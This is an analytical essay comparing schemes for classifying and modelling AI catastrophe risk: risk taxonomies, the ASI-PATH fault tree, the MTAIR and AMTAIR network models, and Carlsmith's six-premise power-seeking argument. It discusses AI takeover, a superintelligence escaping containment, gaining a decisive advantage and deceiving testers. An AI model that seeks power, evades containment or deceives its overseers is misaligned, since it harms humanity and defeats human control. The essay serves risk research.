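Chin selects six risks that researchers commonly discuss and gives each a chain from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence.

| Risk | Intent | Who acts | Chain | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | intentional | humans | capable model → release of a weapon → mass deaths | 2001 US anthrax attacks |
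| Cyber offense | intentional | variable | capable model → attack → failure of infrastructure | Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges |
| Sudden loss of control | variable | AI | superintelligence → bioweapons and drones → extinction | 1973 coup in Chile |
| Gradual loss of control | unintentional | variable | generally capable AI → loss of jobs → loss of autonomy | 2010 Flash Crash |
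| Environmental | unintentional | variable | power-hungry data centers → more carbon-intensive energy → environmental harm | damage to the ozone layer |
| Geopolitical | unintentional | variable | unstable relations → almost any trigger → war | Cold War proxy wars |

The comparisons illustrate mechanisms but give little indication of scale. The anthrax attacks killed five people, and the Flash Crash cut the value of US stocks by almost $1 trillion, but prices largely recovered within half an hour.

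Intent and "who acts" are two of Chin's seven dimensions. The others are whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, whether one agent or many cause the harm, whether the causal chain is direct or runs through feedback loops, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is a direct or a knock-on effect. Some of the labels are debatable. Chin describes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as mostly confined to those involved in the activity, which fits a pandemic poorly. Chin also labels gradual loss of control "competent" in the summary table but "variable" in the detailed discussion. Several forecasters would probably apply the labels inconsistently too.

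Critch and Tsimerman cover a narrower outcome, omnicide, which means the killing of all or almost all humans. They divide it into five classes. One is unintentional omnicide, and the other four are omnicide intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals and by AI.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sort scenarios by how bad they get rather than by what causes them. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a rough estimate of the economic damage. They then defined three degrees:

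- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain, like a coding assistant that deletes a company's database. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from a US Department of Homeland Security threshold. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
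- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The scheme has two axes, severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both. A disaster that does $10 trillion of damage in a week would therefore have the same position on both axes as one that does that much over a decade. They also exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so the scheme doesn't cover the milder version of the gradual pathway.

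Other sources classify the risks differently. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts fast catastrophes by whether an AI system gains access to something that could already cause a disaster, causes one by purely digital means, or has to engineer something new in the physical world. According to ASIS, an association for security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under malfunctions, along with fabricated information and flawed code.

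### One war in three schemes

Critch and Tsimerman classify the drone war in their story as intentional killing by states. Nobody in the story wants to kill everyone, but the governments intend their drones to kill some people. Critch and Tsimerman extend that intent to all the deaths, much as the law can treat bystanders' deaths as murder when they result from an intentional killing.

In Chin's scheme, the same war fits best under geopolitical risk, an unintentional category, because it grows out of an escalating rivalry. It could also go next to cyber offense, an intentional category, where Chin mentions autonomous weapons as a similar risk. For Stix and colleagues, intent is irrelevant. They give an AI system that escalates a military conflict as an example of Bounded loss of control. They reason that people could usually contain the war eventually. This war kills almost everyone, so it's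 closer to Strict loss of control.

The table compares it with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030.

| Scheme | Drone war | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Chin | geopolitical, unintentional | sudden loss of control, intent variable |
| Critch and Tsimerman | intentional, by states | intentional, by AI |
| Stix and colleagues | Strict, or Bounded if people contain it | Strict |

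The labels affect both the estimates and the remedies. Suppose two people agree that a war like this has a 2% chance and that all other intentional catastrophes together have a 3% chance. The one who counts the war as intentional would report a 5% risk of intentional catastrophe, and the one who doesn't would report 3%. Chin's suggestions for intentional risks include identity checks on customers, which would not stop a government from automating its own army.

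### Three tests of a list

Forecasters can't simply add up the probabilities of entries that overlap. Chin's extinction pathway for sudden loss of control includes bioweapons, so someone who wants the total risk from bioweapons has to look under at least two headings. Critch and Tsimerman avoid overlap by putting each scenario in the first class that fits, but this makes each class's probability depend on the order of the classes. They put states before AI, so a war in which both a government and an AI system intend mass killing counts only in the state class. The probability for the AI class would therefore understate the chance that AI systems kill on purpose.

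Critch and Tsimerman call their five classes exhaustive. This seems right for killings, because the deaths are either intended or not. But the classes leave out extinction through falling birth rates and takeovers that leave people alive. The second omission is large if Ryan Greenblatt is right that a typical takeover would spare some people. The classes also cover a small group's seizure of power only if it leads to mass killing, and Chin mentions such seizures only briefly, as related to weapons risks.

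An entry should be specific enough that a forecaster can say what would have to happen first. "Unintentional omnicide" is too broad because it includes every way of killing everyone by accident. Critch and Tsimerman's example, a machine economy that covers farmland with solar panels until people starve, is only one of them. The problem seems to be common, since Stix and colleagues found 28 of their 40 scenarios too vague for even a rough estimate of damage.

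The last two tests are hard to pass together. A yes-or-no division covers everything because its classes are broad, but that also makes them hard to reason about. Chin's pathways are easier to follow, but each shows one scenario for its risk, and Chin says that neither the risks nor the pathways are exhaustive. A sensible compromise is to start with a broad division, list specific pathways under each class, and leave room for missing ones.

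### Why no list can be shown to be complete

Listing the ways an AI system could fail is harder than doing the same for an elevator. An elevator's parts stay the same, so an engineer can list them and ask how each could fail, though the list might still miss some combinations. AI systems gain abilities from one version to the next, and their users keep connecting them to new tools and giving them new responsibilities. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the gap as the set of behaviors that matter minus those that evaluators have adequately characterized. Nobody can measure that gap, because nobody fully knows which behaviors matter.

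Chin's bioweapons pathway shows how a list can go out of date. In this pathway, AI helps people follow existing routes to a weapon, because as of 2025 there were no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown ones. If a later model could suggest new routes, the pathway would need another branch, and safeguards built around the known routes might not stop someone using a new one. A forecaster in 2025 could have listed "AI finds a new route" as a possibility but couldn't have described the route.

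Lists also repeat the gaps in earlier lists. Chin chose three of the six risks because AI companies already test for them, and Stix and colleagues drew their scenarios from published work. A pathway may appear in both lists only because both drew on the same earlier discussions.

An "other" branch partly accounts for pathways missing from the list. Someone who gives the listed pathways a combined probability of 8% and stops there is assuming that the unlisted ones have no chance. Adding 2% for "other" brings the total to 10%. If someone then describes a new pathway and gives it 1%, that 1% should normally come out of "other", leaving the total at 10%. Otherwise the estimate would rise whenever anyone thought of another one. It should rise only if the discovery shows that catastrophe could happen more easily than people thought.

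The "other" branch has no specified mechanism, so nobody can break it into steps, watch for its early signs or design a safeguard for it, and its probability is mostly a guess. Earlier lists may give some guidance. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that discussion of AI risk largely focused on misuse and abrupt takeover. The idea of gradual disempowerment had precursors, but many lists from that period would have left it out. That is a reason not to give "other" a tiny probability, although it doesn't establish whether 2% is a better estimate than 5%.

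### What vivid scenarios can and can't do

Near the end of *AI 2027*, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, the AI releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and drones kill the few survivors. Each of these details makes the story easier to picture but less likely. A takeover in mid-2030 that uses biological weapons can't be more probable than a takeover at any time by any means. People often judge the more detailed story more likely anyway, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a story has ten details and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening.

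Critch and Tsimerman would reply that they offer their scenarios as possibilities. They wrote them for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?" If someone thinks there is no way extinction could happen, a single coherent story is enough to answer them, however unlikely it is. By the same reasoning, one wrong detail doesn't refute a pathway. In the story that ends with solar panels on the farmland, customers in 2026 get upset when they have to deal with a human instead of a machine. That hasn't obviously come true, but the rest of the story doesn't depend on it.

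This reply is fair, but it shows only that the probability is above zero, which could mean 0.01% or 50%. Scenarios can still improve an estimate that was too low. Chin notes that arguments for sudden takeover typically leave out how an AI would physically cause a catastrophe, and a reader who can't picture any mechanism may dismiss all such arguments. After reading *AI 2027*, that reader might raise the estimate for a good reason, or only because the story is gripping. To help tell which, the reader can write down a probability for the general pathway beforehand, then ask which step the story made more believable. A reader who can't name one should probably go back to the original number.

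## Connecting events with fault trees and networks

A scenario like *AI 2027* describes a sequence of events but doesn't show which of them the ending depends on. For example, the AI releases biological weapons and then uses drones to kill the few survivors, but it could presumably have killed them some other way. Two kinds of diagram can show these dependencies. A fault tree works back from a failure to the combinations of events that would produce it. A Bayesian network shows which variables affect the probabilities of others.

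### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers have used fault trees for decades to study the safety of nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for AI and named it ASI-PATH. The event at the top of the tree is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Below it, gates join the events that would bring it about. An AND gate needs every event beneath it to happen, while an OR gate needs only one. The upper layers of ASI-PATH contain only AND gates:

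- The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
  - Superintelligence is possible through self-improvement.
  - People build a "seed AI" that can design a more intelligent successor, which designs another, and so on.
  - Containment fails.
- The superintelligence uses its advantage to cause a catastrophe.
  - Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
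  - It doesn't make its own goals safe.
  - Nothing deters it.

Preventing any one of the six lower conditions prevents the catastrophe by this route, but some of them may be hard to prevent in practice. Barrett and Baum include the possibility that an AI makes its own goals safe, because some researchers have argued that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative. Others think an AI with a goal as harmless as playing chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that nothing could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. If he is right, the probability that deterrence fails is 100%, and the catastrophe can be stopped only by preventing one of the other five conditions.

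The OR gates are lower down. People could build a seed AI from a new design, by emulating a whole human brain, or in some other way, and blocking one of these routes leaves the others open. Brain emulation has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. The new designs include AI with human-level general ability and AI that is excellent at AI research but below human level at most other things.

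Containment can fail at two stages. Limits on "takeoff", the run of self-improvement, may fail, and so may measures to contain the finished superintelligence. Barrett and Baum join these failures with "or" in one sentence but require both in the next. Requiring both makes more sense, because an AI that never takes off leaves no superintelligence to contain. The choice matters because if each stage had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 25% of the time with an AND gate and 75% of the time with an OR gate.

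The most detailed branch covers three human approaches to giving the AI safe goals: proving mathematically before launch that the goals are safe, rewarding and punishing the AI as it learns, and anything else. Each approach can fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has a bug, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these can happen before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 possible failures.

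Barrett and Baum also show where five interventions would act:

| Intervention | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Review boards for risky research | every way of building a seed AI, and building a superintelligence without containment |
| Support for safety research | all 30 ways of failing to make the goals safe |
| Enhancing human abilities | slow takeoffs, in which people might keep up |
| Confinement built into the AI | a superintelligence escaping |
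| Other AIs that enforce limits | a superintelligence escaping |

An intervention may work better on some branches than on others. For example, they suggested that a review board might have more influence over a large project to imitate parts of the brain than over an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. They gave no probabilities for the events or interventions because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research.

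Later work dropped several of ASI-PATH's assumptions. The tree covers only AI that improves itself recursively, and it requires a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither, since people could lose influence to many ordinary systems at once. Barrett and Baum also assumed, "without committing our own views", that a superintelligence having such an advantage isn't in itself a catastrophe, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome. The focus on self-improvement remains more relevant, since the steps toward superintelligence that Christiano described in his November 2026 interview also begin with AI systems automating AI research.

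### From a diagram of disagreements to MTAIR

*Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps disagreements rather than events. Its diagram connects about fifteen contested questions to the arguments, scenarios and research strategies that each answer supports. The questions include whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and whether current machine learning methods can scale up to AGI. Someone who expects a sudden jump, for example, has less reason to rely on correcting mistakes along the way.

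Cottier and Shah warned that their arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical implications, so nobody could calculate a risk from the diagram. They concentrated on AI systems that work against people. One commenter pointed out that this focus leaves out misuse and non-technical questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to extend this diagram and turn it into a model that could produce numbers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) introduced a preliminary version, and *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarized the work. The model consists of modules, each a small diagram. The project uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for roughly what others call AGI.

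| Module | What it covers | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and general beliefs | what human evolution and similar cases suggest about AI | arrival and takeoff |
| Paths to advanced AI | hardware, algorithms, neuroscience and competition between developers | when the AI arrives and in what form |
| Takeoff | how fast AI improves afterward, and whether one system leads or many do | the time left to correct mistakes, and the leader's advantage |
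| Learned optimization | whether training produces a system with goals of its own | whether people can correct it |
| Safety research | whether particular research programs succeed | whether developers can align the AI in advance or correct it later |
| Failure modes | misalignment, decisive advantage and influence-seeking | the final outcomes |

In this model, misalignment occurs only if the AI arrives, nobody aligns it in advance, and people can't correct it as they go. The model then has two main kinds of outcome. In one, a project gains a decisive advantage and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This can happen because the AI is misaligned or because its owners misuse an AI that obeys them perfectly, so the outcome includes some seizures of power by a small group.

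In the other kind of outcome, nobody has a decisive advantage and people lose control to many systems. The systems might pursue targets that drift away from what people want, or might seek influence and then fail together after society has come to depend on them. Every system might also do what its owner wants, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value. ASI-PATH has no branch for any of these possibilities.

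Some parts of the model come close to a calculation. One module treats a project as having taken over the world economically once it accounts for more than half of world output. To use invented numbers, a project that starts at 1% of output and doubles every six months, while everyone else's output stays constant, would pass half in about 3.3 years. Rivals only one year behind would probably catch up before then. The MTAIR team regards this as a difficult way to take over, because people have taken over countries and companies by manipulation without first owning half of everything.

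In the quantitative phase, the team planned to fill the whole model with probabilities from experts, which users could replace with their own. A computer would then draw thousands of sets of inputs at random and record how often each outcome followed. Most of this didn't happen during the original project. Englander, one of its leaders, wrote in a comment that the team had not yet reached much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation of expert views. In the project's post *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team was still asking readers how to proceed.

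*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* followed in 2023 with a working interactive model of about 150 objects, into which users can type their own estimates. But its main calculation uses the six steps of an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, not the modules of the MTAIR map. MTAIR therefore has many numbers for a much simpler chain of steps but few for its detailed network.

### How a Bayesian network differs from a fault tree

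In the MTAIR map, a fast takeoff leaves less time to correct a misaligned system and widens the leading project's advantage over its rivals. Someone who estimated the probabilities of these two problems separately and multiplied them would miss that the problems tend to occur together.

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable, and arrows to that node from the variables that directly affect its probability, known as its parents. Each node comes with a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete set of outcomes is the product of one entry from each table:

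P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards, a safety test before release and monitoring afterward, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a race between developers, in which tired staff rush the test and also neglect the monitoring. The race is a parent of both safeguards:

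| | Race (20%) | No race (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard fails | 42% | 2% | 10% |
| Both fail | 17.64% | 0.04% | about 3.6% |

Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, since 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. Within each column the failures are independent, so the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0356. That is more than three times the result of multiplying the overall rates, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

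The shared cause also makes extra safeguards less useful. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would cut the risk that all of them fail from 1% to 0.1% if they were independent. Because a race could weaken all three, it cuts the risk only from 3.6% to about 1.5%. Keeping the original two safeguards and halving the chance of a race does nearly as well, cutting the risk to 1.8%.

Shared causes can sometimes lower the risk. If one failure were enough for disaster, the risk would be 19% with independent safeguards and about 16% with the race, because the failures would more often happen together.

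A fault tree can include the race too, if its author puts the race beneath both safeguards and calculates accordingly. The danger is that people often write 10% in each box and multiply. The deeper difference between the two diagrams is in how they join events. An AND gate settles the outcome completely once its inputs are known, while a table in a Bayesian network can leave it uncertain. For example:

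| Safeguards that fail | Chance of disaster with an AND gate | Chance of disaster in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 60% |
| Only the test | 0% | 5% |
| Only the monitoring | 0% | 2% |
| Neither | 0% | 0.1% |

With the race included, the overall chance of disaster is about 3.6% with the AND gate and 2.7% with the network. The network allows for lucky escapes when both safeguards fail, and for disasters that neither safeguard was designed to stop. An AND gate is a probability table containing only 0% and 100%, so anyone can rewrite a fault tree as a Bayesian network.

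A network also makes it easy to reason backward from evidence. If the safety test fails, the chance that a race is under way rises from 20% to 84%, because races account for 8.4 percentage points of the test's 10% chance of failing. That in turn raises the chance that the monitoring fails from 10% to about 36%. A failed test is therefore a reason to trust the monitoring less, even without direct evidence about it.

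In MTAIR, an arrow means only that information about one variable helps to estimate the other, not that one causes the other. This is enough for a forecast but not for choosing a policy. Suppose races and failed safeguards tend to occur together because weak regulation causes both. A race would be evidence that safeguards will fail, but ending it without changing the regulation would not make the safeguards more reliable. Barrett and Baum's interventions require causal arrows, because each intervention is supposed to change the events its arrows point to.

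Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent pathways such as gradual disempowerment, where corporate wealth and policy reinforce each other. A modeler can avoid the loop by using separate variables for each year, so that wealth in 2030 affects policy in 2031, which affects wealth in 2032. This adds many variables to the network.

### The cost of detail

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Each additional cause doubles that number, so ten causes require 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An expert spending one minute on each would need about 17 hours for a single variable. Most of the answers would be little better than guesses, because nobody has a considered opinion on the chance of catastrophe given that the first, fourth and seventh causes are present and the other seven are absent.

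Grouping the causes reduces how many numbers the modeler needs. Suppose five of them affect whether developers can control their systems, five affect whether governments can respond, and only those two variables affect the outcome directly. The three tables then need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 numbers. But the modeler has to assume that the ten causes affect the outcome only through control and government response. If a cause such as a race also makes accidents more damaging, the smaller network will leave out that effect.

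Another shortcut is to assume that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the outcome. Ten causes then need only ten numbers, but the assumption rules out causes that are harmless alone and dangerous together, which many AI pathways involve. For example, a capable model and a person who wants to misuse it may each do little damage without the other.

Detail also helps because people often find narrow questions easier to answer. Jakub Krys defends a detailed risk model against the suggestion that experts could simply estimate the total, saying that in his team's experience elicitation works better with the detailed model. He treats whether the answers combine into a reliable total as a separate question. Even if experts answer each question well, the total may be unreliable if the network leaves out a connection like the one between the race and the safeguards.

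### Extracting networks from texts with language models

Building such a model by hand takes a long time, even before anyone fills in the tables. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis (Meyer, 2025), estimates in its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that formalizing an argument by hand, as MTAIR did, takes 200 to 400 expert-hours. The thesis describes AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do this work.

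AMTAIR works in two stages. First, a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude reads a text and lists its main claims and which ones influence others. The software then generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text. If the author gives no number, the model has to turn words such as "likely" into one. Keeping the stages separate lets a person check the links between claims before the model assigns any probabilities.

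Meyer began with a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, then moved on to Carlsmith's argument. According to the design chapter (*AMTAIR*), the system turned that argument into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows in minutes.

For comparison with AMTAIR, two people independently extracted a network from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. They took four to six hours each, while AMTAIR took under two minutes. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on the core structure, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper gives few explicit probabilities, so they had to interpret phrases like "may intensify", which Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could place anywhere from 40% to 70%. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* also notes that some variables, such as compromised political decision-making,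 affect several pathways. Like the race between developers, these are shared causes, which separate estimates for each pathway would miss.

The comparison supports separating structure from probability, but it doesn't show how accurate AMTAIR is, because it measured agreement between two people, not between them and the software. Meyer describes the validation as preliminary, and the design chapter's summary of results is mostly a prediction of what a full validation "would likely" find. The chapter's figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is a guess at how accurate the system needs to be, not a measurement.

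The published numbers also contain mistakes that simple arithmetic can reveal. In the textbook example, it rains 20% of the time, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't, so it runs 32.2% of the time overall. The output lists 44.8% for the sprinkler and 32.2% for wet grass, so the two figures seem to be swapped. The six probabilities the thesis lists for Carlsmith's argument multiply to about 6.4%, but the thesis gives the result as 5%.

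When a text leaves out a probability, AMTAIR assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no event with no other information. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but 50% is a strong claim if the event is human extinction. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 and would probably make fewer mistakes today, but even a model that made none couldn't recover a probability that the author never had in mind.

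### When experts disagree about the arrows

Experts can agree on how likely each failure is and still disagree about the overall risk. Suppose one expert thinks a race would weaken both safeguards, as in the example, and another thinks the two failures are unrelated. Both would say that each safeguard fails 10% of the time, but the first should put the chance of both failing at 3.6% and the second at 1%. Asking only for the individual failure rates would not reveal that they disagree about how the failures are connected.

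Barrett and Baum had the same problem with gates. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and any other measure. One might be enough. For example, an AI that stays open to correction may not need safe goals at the start. But an AI might need all of them, since safe goals are little use if they change during takeoff. Barrett and Baum didn't know which was right, so they labeled the gate "AND/OR?".

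Suppose each of the four measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough for safety, safety fails only when all four fail (an AND gate), and the probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four are necessary, a single failure is enough (an OR gate), and the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Refining the 30% figure would make much less difference than finding out which gate is correct.

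Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the structure a probability. Someone who thinks the two gates are equally likely would put the risk of failure at about 38%. That average is reasonable for a bet, but it is far from both possible values, so it makes sense to report the 0.8% and the 76% too.

Evidence can favor one structure over another. If the two networks from the experts who disagree about the race start with equal weight, the average chance that both safeguards fail is about 2.3%. If both safeguards do fail in the first case anyone observes, the weight on the network with the race should rise to about 78%, because that network gave the outcome 3.6 times the probability that the other did. There are few such observations for catastrophes, though smaller incidents may help if they have the same causes.

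A missing arrow is also easy to misread. A reader of Cottier and Shah's diagram asked about an arrow from agent-like AGI to people being outcompeted economically, and suggested pointing it somewhere else. One of the authors was no longer certain why the arrow was there, but replied that the suggested connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Leaving out weak connections is sensible in a drawing for human readers, but in a Bayesian network a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on the other, not that the effect is small.

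Some experts reject a model's whole structure rather than a single link in it. A few of the reviewers who gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps left gaps because they were reluctant to accept how he had divided the problem. An average of the completed answers therefore leaves out the people who objected most to the questions. Participants in a workshop on the model in *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* wanted to split one of the steps in two. They also found it hard to separate AI takeover from catastrophes caused by rapid change with no single culprit.

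Nobody can average over every possible structure. Even if experts agree on ten variables and the order in which they occur, there are 45 possible arrows and about 35 trillion ways to include or omit them. Modelers have to choose a few networks that represent real disagreements. They can find those disagreements by going through pairs of variables before asking for any probabilities. For each pair, they ask every expert whether learning the value of the first variable would change their estimate of the second if they already knew everything else that affects the second. In the example, the expert who believes in the race would say that a failed test makes them more pessimistic about the monitoring, unless they already knew whether a race was under way. The other expert would say that a failed test doesn't change their view of the monitoring at all.

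## Multiplying probabilities along one pathway

The simplest structure to put numbers on is a single chain, in which every event has to happen. The best-known example for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. That forecast is out of date, but the argument is still useful for seeing the strengths and weaknesses of multiplication, because so many people have filled in their own numbers.

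### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and their models of the world are accurate enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. A system can meet this definition without being AGI, because it only has to excel at some of these tasks.

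| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
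| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise was mostly Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by research from his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He gave the second 80% because planning and strategic awareness seemed necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of the work people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly covered the possibility that collections of specialized systems would do that work without planning.

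The third premise is the hardest to parse because it compares two difficulties. Developers only need a system that won't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, rather than in all possible circumstances. Carlsmith thought even this might be hard, because developers don't directly control or understand the objectives that training produces. He assigned the premise a probability no higher than 40%, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone wanted to deploy them, unless the systems deceived the testers.

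If dangerous systems are easier to build and tempting to use, somebody will probably use one. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to go first and the others to feel pressure to follow. He doubted the fourth premise mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and prompt a response, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the disempowerment of humanity, so he gave the fifth premise 40%. His 95% for the last premise is largely a value judgment, and someone who expects AI systems to create a good future by themselves could put it much lower.

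Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### What has changed since 2021

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note on the revision gives only the new total. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the product would have been only 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%, so he must have raised at least one of the later premises or given more weight to catastrophes outside the chain. The fifth premise is a likely candidate, because he had told one reviewer he was thinking of revising it. He thought that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than his 40% implied.

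By late 2026 the first two premises look nearly settled. Companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, which is strong evidence for the premise about incentives, and AI systems are producing the mathematical results that alarmed Christiano. It's debatable whether any existing system fully meets the APS definition, because Carlsmith had in mind systems that could almost fully automate the relevant tasks. But developers have another 44 years to build one. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives the 9.9% above. The remaining doubt about them makes little difference, since setting each to 95% gives 8.9%.

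The other four estimates may need to change too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise covered every arrival date up to 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. There is much less time if the systems arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Raising that premise to 60% brings the total to about 15%. But someone who thinks the fairly nice behavior of current models is good evidence might lower it to 20%, which brings the total back to 5%. Someone whose p(doom) hasn't changed since 2021 could therefore have made two large changes to their estimates that cancel out.

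### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The totals from twelve published reviews range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises, and their median total in May 2023 was 1%. The table leaves out two anonymous reviewers, as well as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used three steps instead of six.

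| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
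| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

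Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the spread. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 400, and his 0.5% for disempowerment contributes another factor of 80. The same two premises account for about half of the gap between Carlsmith and Kokotajlo, or more than two-thirds on a ratio scale. Both premises also had plenty of room to rise, since raising a 40% step to certainty multiplies the total by 2.5, while raising a 95% step to certainty raises it by only about 5%.

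The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They thought dangerous systems were likely, but that people would probably contain them. Carlsmith didn't move far toward their overall estimate, partly because the sixth premise seemed to him largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record counts for less. They gave that premise 40%, compared with his 95%.

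Some of the others disagreed about timelines, and that disagreement is now the most dated. Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at about 2%, but Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, while the engineer put feasibility at 90% and the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at only 10%. Setting feasibility to 100% raises Wallace's total to about 17% and the engineer's to about 2.5%. Neither has endorsed these totals, and Wallace might well change his other answers, since he suspected that people would learn to understand such systems' goals as they learned to build them.

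### The multiple-stage fallacy

The usual criticism of Carlsmith's method is that a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and ended up at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

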